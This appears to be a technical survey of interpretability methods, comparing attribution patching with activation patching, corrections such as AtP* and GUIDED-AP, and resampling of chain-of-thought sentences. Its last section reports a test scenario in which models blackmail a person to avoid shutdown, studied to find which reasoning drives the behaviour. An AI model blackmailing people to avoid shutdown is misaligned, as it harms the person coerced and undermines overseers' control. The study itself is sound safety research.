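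Before relying on one description, a researcher can write new passages that should activate the feature and similar passages that shouldn't. For the feature that responds to "stop", the latter would include passages about bus stops. Liu and colleagues automate this test and require a success rate of at least 80% on each kind of passage. A team that plans to use a feature to monitor conversations in Serbian should write the passages in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets.

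## Estimating causal effects from gradients and checking them by intervention

Even an accurate description of when a neuron is active doesn't show that the model uses the neuron for anything. Activation patching tests that with a pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use one prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and another that names Beijing. They run the model on the Barcelona prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, and measure how the model's score for "Spain" changes. If *a* is the original activation, *a* + δ the replacement and *M* the score, then

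effect = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*)

Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from a slope:

estimate = (gradient of *M* at *a*) · δ

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the activation starts to move. Multiplying it by δ assumes the rate stays the same all the way to the replacement value.

One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the slope for every component at once. With an ordinary run on each of the two prompts, the method takes three passes. Activation patching would need a separate run for each neuron at each token, or 2.7 billion runs for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on correcting attribution patching, timed both methods on layers of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. The gradient estimates took about 0.3 seconds per layer, while patching every neuron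 took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

A measured effect is exact only for the chosen pair of prompts and the chosen score. A neuron that recognises city names may have the same activation for Barcelona and Beijing, so swapping the two has no measured effect, though an activation from a prompt about fruit might ruin the answer. A neuron that makes all country names more likely affects the probability of "Spain" but not the gap between "Spain" and "China". Later components can also adjust to a replacement and hide part of what the patched component does. Averaging over many prompts hides other effects, such as those of a few components that Kramár and colleagues found mattered only for a particular name.

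### Where the straight line fails

Attribution patching gives the wrong estimate when the score changes nonlinearly as the activation moves toward its replacement. Suppose that moving the activation a fraction *t* of the way changes the score by 0.5*t* − 0.2*t*². The slope at the start is 0.50, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.50, but the full replacement changes the score by only 0.30.

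Attention produces a more extreme case. An attention head takes information from earlier tokens, using weights that add up to one. When one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes barely affect it, so the gradient is close to zero. With two tokens, the first token's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is its lead over the second. At *s* = 8 the weight is 0.9997. Replacing a component's activation so that *s* drops to −2 reduces the weight to 0.12, a fall of 0.88, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.003, so attribution patching would rank the replaced component far too low.

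Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient estimate of the reduction is 5% too large, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues fix the attention problem by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. To address cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, removing a different layer's contribution each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, so that the two parts can't cancel every time. They call the combination AtP\* and recommend it for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend using only the attention fix for attention components, and the plain estimate for neurons, because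 cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

The choice of score can make every estimate zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, give the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. KL divergence is zero before any replacement and can never be negative, so the original run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero for every component.

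### How much the agreement varies

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with activation patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, scoring the connections between components instead of the components themselves. R² was 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53. They conclude from the slope that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but scatter also flattens a fitted line. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the correlation and slope imply that the estimates and the measured effects had almost the same spread, so a general doubling is unlikely. For several outliers, the researchers traced how the score changed between the original and replacement values and found a curve like the one above, so those connections were probably overestimated.

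Despite the weak agreement, keeping the connections with the largest estimates worked well for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular task. On two of three tasks, it was better than ACDC, an automated search that makes real interventions, at recovering the circuits people had found by hand. Separating important connections from unimportant ones doesn't require accurate estimates of effect size. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect reference.

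The agreement can differ greatly between two models that do the same job. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* tested two robot-control models by altering their instructions, for instance swapping "left" and "right", and by patching layers in the part of each model that generates movements.

| Model | Pearson correlation with activation patching | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
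| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The reported *p*-value for π0.5 implies about 60 comparisons. If they were independent, the 95% interval for its Pearson correlation would run from about −0.16 to 0.33, far below the result for GR00T. Swapped directions caused some of the worst errors. In four layers of π0.5, the estimates were close to zero, but the effects measured by intervention were strongly negative. Without the swapped directions, the rank correlation rose to 0.25, but the Pearson correlation stayed near 0.1. Replacing a whole layer's output is a large change, which may make a linear estimate less accurate, but the same kind of replacement caused little trouble in GR00T. A team therefore can't rely on agreement measured on a different model.

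### Bounding the effects that the estimates miss

If researchers measure the components with the largest estimates, they will find any that the gradient overstated. A component with a large effect and a small estimate never reaches that stage. Kramár and colleagues propose a test for such missed effects:

1. Set aside the components with the largest estimates, such as the top 1,024, and measure them directly.
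2. Choose a random subset of the remaining components, patch all of them at once, and record the change in the score. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
3. For each component, compare the average change for subsets that included it with the average for subsets that didn't. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
4. Find the smallest effect size that a statistical test can rule out for every one of these components.

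Suppose subsets with a certain neuron change the score by 0.31 on average and subsets without it by 0.30, and the difference has a standard error of 0.02. The 99% upper limit for the neuron's effect is about 0.01 + 2.33 × 0.02 = 0.057. If no other component has a higher limit, the researchers can be 99% confident that they haven't missed an effect larger than 0.057. They don't need to adjust for testing thousands of components, because the claim is false only if some component's effect exceeds 0.057, and there was at most a 1% chance that this component's limit would fall below its true effect.

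Every run gives information about all the components, so the test needs far fewer runs than measuring each one separately. But it assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up. If one neuron takes over when another is replaced, the pair may have a large effect that neither has alone, and the differences between subsets will mix individual and joint effects. The test also assumes that the changes are roughly normally distributed, although researchers can use a bootstrap if they aren't.

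### Predicting the error from curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to predict which estimates are wrong. They split the error into a part caused by curvature at the starting point and a remainder:

effect − estimate = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + remainder

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slopes change as the activation moves. Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate:

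reliability score = |δᵀ*H*δ| / (2 × |estimate|)

For the curve 0.5*t* − 0.2*t*², the curvature term is −0.20 and the score is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Adding the curvature term to the estimate of 0.50 gives the true effect of 0.30, because the curve is quadratic and so has no remainder.

Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could detect estimates with errors above 50%, using 3,600 attention heads and neurons from Pythia-410M. With a cut-off of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, and 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad and that the score flagged about 30% of the good ones. Those error rates would normally give an AUROC of at least 0.79, but the reported AUROC is 0.70. The highest scores may have been less informative than the moderate ones, or the figures may describe slightly different sets.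 In a separate breakdown, AUROC was above 0.97 except for the quarter of components with the smallest replacements or the smallest effects.

The curvature came mostly from the rest of the network. Curvature measured over the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the component made the estimates worse.

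The same term can correct the estimates. When one correction overshoots, Zhang and Wang split the replacement into several smaller steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to".

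| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching ranked one head 27th, though its true effect was the seventh largest. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the cut-off, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction doubled the error because the replacements were too large for the curvature at the starting point to predict their effects well. On the facts task, even the five-step version barely helped. If the score changes smoothly, splitting a replacement into five steps should reduce the largest possible remainder 25-fold, so smooth curvature probably isn't the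 main cause of the error there.

The correction also takes more computation than measuring the effect directly. It needs one forward and two backward passes for each component, while a direct measurement needs only one forward pass. When Zhang and colleagues ran the one-step correction on 256 neurons of Gemma-2-9B, it took about 0.07 seconds per neuron, compared with 0.004 to 0.009 seconds for an intervention. A researcher who distrusts a particular estimate is therefore usually better off measuring the effect. Zhang and Wang's work is more useful for explaining where the errors come from.

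### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

When researchers replace an estimate with a measured effect, they also learn how wrong the estimate was. If other estimates have similar errors, a few measurements can improve the estimates for components that nobody measured. GUIDED-AP, which Zhang and colleagues developed with Minxing Zheng, relies on this. The toy case below has five components and enough time for three measurements. The researchers don't know the last two columns in advance.

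| Component | Estimate | True effect | Error (true effect − estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The obvious plan is to measure the three components with the largest estimates. This leaves an error of 0.05 in each of components 4 and 5, for a total of 0.10.

Now suppose the researchers measure components 1, 3 and 5. They use 3 and 5 as a pilot sample of typical components, and the median of those two errors is −0.055. Adding this to the estimates for components 2 and 4 gives 0.145 and −0.005, which are wrong by 0.025 and 0.005, for a total error of 0.03. Leaving component 2 unmeasured added error, but the correction removed more than that because all the errors had the same sign and most were about the same size.

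In the real method, the researchers sort a layer's neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and measure eight neurons from each. They use the median error of these 64 pilot neurons to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. They then measure the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot, for a total of 256 measurements.

On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17.4% on names, 26.2% on facts and 19.9% on matching verbs to their subjects, compared with using the same running time to check the largest estimates. Each result covers 100 groups of prompts and three layers. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the reductions were between 14% and 18%. The errors were already small. In a subset of the Gemma prompts, uncorrected attribution patching was off by only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect. That is far below the 61% in the previous table,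 which covers a different kind of component and only the five largest effects, so an error rate for one set of components is weak evidence about the rate for another. Both methods also found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so a team that only wants a short list gains little from the correction.

The pilot has to represent typical neurons. Zhang and colleagues also tried measuring only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and shifting the remaining estimates by the median error of those 256. This raised the error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it for two of the three tasks on Gemma, because neurons with large estimates have unusual errors. The median also worked better than the mean in all nine settings. In the toy case, the mean error of the three largest estimates is −0.113, and shifting components 4 and 5 by that much would leave a total error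 of about 0.13, which is worse than no correction.

### Why correction needs the sign of an error and selection needs its size

Over many prompts for the same task, researchers can learn how each component's estimate tends to be wrong. Suppose component A's estimate is always 0.10 too high, while component B's is 0.30 too high on half the prompts and 0.30 too low on the rest. Subtracting 0.10 corrects A's estimate, so researchers don't need to measure A. No constant correction helps B because its errors average to zero, but its estimate is still off by 0.30 on every prompt, so researchers should measure B.

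A correction has to predict the signed error, while a rule for choosing what to measure has to predict the size of the error remaining after correction. A correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. If the average error is −0.10, subtracting a correction of −0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but subtracting −0.25 leaves 0.15, which is worse than making no correction.

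Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 measurements on one set of prompts, found each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new groups of prompts. This is prediction-powered inference applied to one head at a time, except that they did not choose the measurements at random. On facts, the error in the average effects fell by 75% to 79%, with no measurements on the new prompts. Using the 1,600 measured effects as the averages produced 6 to 15 times more error, so the gradient estimates still reduced the error a lot.

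On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%. A likely cause, according to the researchers, is that they measured heads on the prompts where the heads' estimates were largest, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its usual error. Choosing prompts at random for each head would remove this bias, but it would use more of the measurements on heads that hardly matter.

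Learning which heads to measure was less successful. On the names task in Qwen3-8B, it reduced errors by 7% to 12% when the computation used for learning was spread over 10,000 prompts. With 16 measurements per prompt, it did worse than measuring the heads with the largest estimates on facts in both models and on names in Qwen2.5-7B. For a few hundred prompts, measuring the heads with the largest estimates is better. Where correcting the averages works, it saves as much computation as it requires after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

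### Interventions on steps of reasoning

Researchers can ask the same causal question about the sentences in a model's chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure a sentence's importance by resampling. They let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first group, they keep only the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. The importance is the KL divergence between the final answers in these continuations and those in the second group. They applied this to 20 chains of thought by a 14-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics questions. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so measuring every sentence in a typical chain would take more than 14,000 continuations.

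Earlier studies often used a measure that takes less compute, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. This can miss the sentence that puts the model on course for the right answer. In one example from the study, the task was to find how many binary digits are in the base-16 number 66666. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13, where it switched to converting the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forced answers did not, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

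Bogdan and colleagues also tried two measures based on attention. For the first, they measured how much attention a sentence receives from later sentences through certain heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For the second, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

| Measure | Rank correlation with resampling |
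|---|---|
| Attention received from later sentences | 0.22 |
| Blocking attention, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocking attention, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations for blocking substantial, because resampling is noisy and also includes indirect effects through the sentences in between. This explains why the correlations aren't close to 1, but the measures still aren't good substitutes for resampling. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.22 means that the proxy puts two random sentences in the same order as resampling about 57% of the time, and 0.34 means about 62%. The measures are more convincing for types of sentence, since both resampling and the attention heads gave more weight to sentences that make plans or reconsider earlier steps than to routine calculations.

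Resampling, the reference method, is also flawed. If the model replaces a sentence but states the same idea three sentences later, the idea will look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the chain. It defines a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and calculates importance only from continuations in which the idea never returns.

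The two measures gave different results in a test scenario where four models sometimes blackmail a person to avoid being shut down. With the original measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. With the new one, sentences about planning the blackmail stood out as important, while sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect and were the easiest to remove. Someone reading the chains of thought might well have assumed that self-preservation was the motive.

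The new reference still depends on proxies. A language model classifies each response as blackmail or not, and a text-similarity model detects whether an idea has returned. Keeping only the continuations in which an idea never returns may also select chains that differ in other ways, for example because the model had already switched to another plan. Some of the measured importance could come from those differences.

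The choice of replacement text matters here as much as the choice of prompt pair does in activation patching. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains had little effect on the final decision, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Studies that relied on handwritten edits may therefore have underestimated how much a model's written reasoning influences its actions. The attention-based measures also need a new check, because their correlations of 0.20 to 0.34 are with the older kind of resampling.
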